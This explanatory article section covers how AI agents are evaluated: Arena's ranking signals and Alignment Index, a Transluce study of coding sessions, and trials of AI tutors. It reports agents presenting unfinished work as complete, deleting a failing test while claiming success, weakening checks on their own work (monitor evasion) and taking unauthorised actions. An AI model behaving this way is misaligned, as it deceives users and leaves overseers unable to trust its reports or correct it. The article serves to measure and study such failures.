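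Arena also retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. Dropping a signal on which all models do about equally well hardly changes their order, but it raises the weight of the other signals. Three of the original five signals depended on how users reacted, as do three of the remaining four. If Arena still weights the signals equally, users' reactions have gone from 60% of the score to 75%.

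The same update renamed "confirmed success" to "task completion" without changing how Arena measures it. The old name was more accurate, because the signal records whether the user clicked "approve" and nobody independently checks that the task is complete.

### How far the agent ranking can be trusted

Agent Arena assigns models at random, so it gives good evidence about which models do better for its visitors, and better evidence than comparing companies that each chose their own model. But the retailer's customers need help with different tasks, and the ranking of the models depends on the task. In August, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth overall and third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did reasonably well on code but ranked more than twenty places lower on chat.

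Missing clicks cause a less obvious problem. A task that ends without a click is left out of the task completion score, and the model can influence who clicks. Suppose two agents each complete 800 of 1,000 tasks, and for both agents, 20% of users whose task succeeded click "approve". When the first agent fails, 20% of users click "disapprove". The second agent's failures look finished, so only 5% of users notice and click. The first agent gets 160 approvals and 40 disapprovals, a score of 80%. The second gets 160 and 10, a score of 94%, although it completed the same number of tasks.

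In the sessions behind its launch ranking, Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". It described bluffing as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. A user who believes the job is complete may well click "approve".

The ranking can also depend on how Arena weights the signals. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on task completion with 1,346 points, against 1,338 for Claude Fable 5.2. On the combined coding index, Sonnet came third with 1,329, while Fable had 1,487. On these figures, a buyer who mainly wants users to accept the finished work has no reason to prefer Fable, whose median coding task cost $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet.

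The new scores are also harder to interpret than Arena's ratings for text. In early December Arena (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first among 76 models with 1,432 points, 73 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. That lead can't be converted into a win rate with the formula used for votes, because nobody compared the two models' work side by side. Arena lets readers switch to the raw scores for each signal, which are more useful for judging how large a difference is.

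### Failures that users don't notice

With the Alignment Index, Arena tries to count misconduct that approval doesn't capture. For the first version, released on 8 October, Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. For example, an agent might delete files without permission, credit the user with a decision the user never made, or claim to have run a check that it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and newer generations did better than older ones.

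The first version relied partly on users' objections, so it was weakest on failures that users had missed. On 17 November, Arena began using model graders to read every sampled session in full, including tool calls and their results. Arena also drew clearer boundaries. In one of its examples, a user asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled, and the agent schedules it. Arena counts this as an unauthorised action because asking whether a task has been done doesn't give the agent permission to do it. By the same rule, the retailer's assistant would be at fault if it issued a refund when a customer had only asked whether one had gone through.

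Most models' failure rates rose after these changes, though the models were the same. Their order stayed broadly similar, so it is better evidence than the rates, which depend on how closely the graders look and what Arena counts as a failure.

Arena also stopped relying on judges from a single developer, after finding in September that model judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them. It now uses judges from several AI companies and counts a failure only if a majority agree. This can help a lot when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions contain a real failure, and a single judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 4% of clean sessions. It will find 160 real failures and raise 392 false alarms. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority will find about 179 failures and raise only 46 false alarms. The actual benefit is smaller because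 judges from different companies still make some of the same errors.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, looked for similar failures in about 8,600 real coding sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A model grader checked them for "overselling", which means giving the user a false impression of how complete or well tested the work is, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

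| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test and told the user it had converted the tests. The user would have had to read the changes line by line to discover the deletion.

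Because these failures are so rare, the grader's false alarms could again account for much of the total. Zhang tried to prevent this by checking severe cases by hand and having a second model argue against each severe verdict. The same grader also flagged only about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than that. Unless that rate was far higher on SWE-chat, most of the 1.8% flagged there are real failures. Nobody knows how many severe cases the grader missed.

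The rate of severe overselling also varied with the setting, and was about 18 times as high in one column's real coding sessions as in the other's. Different models, tasks or instructions could explain this, but these figures aren't enough to tell which.

The study gives results for individual models too, but Zhang warns that comparisons between them are unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose people give model A mostly hard jobs and model B mostly easy ones:

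| | Hard sessions | Easy sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% of 900 | 0.5% of 100 | 2.75% |
| Model B | 4% of 100 | 1% of 900 | 1.3% |

Model A oversells less often on both kinds of job, yet its overall rate is more than twice as high. Agent Arena prevents this kind of error by assigning models at random, but a company that lets its employees pick their own model and then compares the models' records could make it.

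### Trials that measure results

Reading whole sessions can reveal that an agent gave a false account of its work, but not whether the work helped anyone. Finding that out requires measuring the result the system was supposed to produce. Education is a useful example because students can like a tutor that teaches them nothing, and schools already measure what students learn. The results of three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, differ even on whether the effect is positive.

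The trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to more than a year of typical progress, when teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Stronger students gained the most. Google was testing its own product, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable.

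The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The combination produced small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy alone. Students seldom used the tutor, although it was available on demand.

The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

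Some of the disagreement may come from how much students used the tutors. A trial that offers a tool to everyone in a group measures the effect of the offer, which is roughly the effect on those who use it multiplied by the share who do. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained 0.26 standard deviations, the group's average would rise by only 0.026. The Tennessee result therefore shows what a school should expect if it simply makes such a tutor available, as many schools would, but the tutor may still help students who use it.

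Low use can't explain the loss at the university. Nor can a different mix of students, unless the tutor harms some of them. If a tutor raises strong students' scores by 0.4 standard deviations and weak students' scores by 0.1, the average gain is 0.25 in a school with equal numbers of each and 0.16 in one where only a fifth are strong. A different mix can shrink the average gain but can't make it negative if every group gains. Something about the tutor, how students used it or how the university measured their progress must have differed. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but the grades alone can't confirm that.

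The three trials differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The students were of different ages and in different countries, one tutor came with a teacher's guidance while another was optional, and the university trial measured final grades instead of mathematics test scores. The average of the three results would be close to zero, a poor forecast for both Sierra Leone and the university.

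Random assignment lets a school conclude that the tutor caused the difference in the trial, but the tutor may not cause the same difference elsewhere. The first result is encouraging for a school in Freetown that plans to have teachers lead eight weeks of lessons with the same tutor. A university that wants to add a tutor to its courses should give more weight to the third result and run its own trial before offering the tutor to everyone.

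Such a trial needs more students than its organisers might expect because classmates share a teacher, so their results aren't independent, just as repeated runs of one task aren't. Suppose a university has 30 classes of 40 students and gives the tutor to half the classes. If the correlation between classmates' results is 0.15, the 1,200 students provide only as much evidence as about 175 independent ones. The trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.42 standard deviations, which is larger than any of the three published results. Adjusting for students' earlier grades or adding more classes would help, but adding students to the same 30 classes would make little difference.
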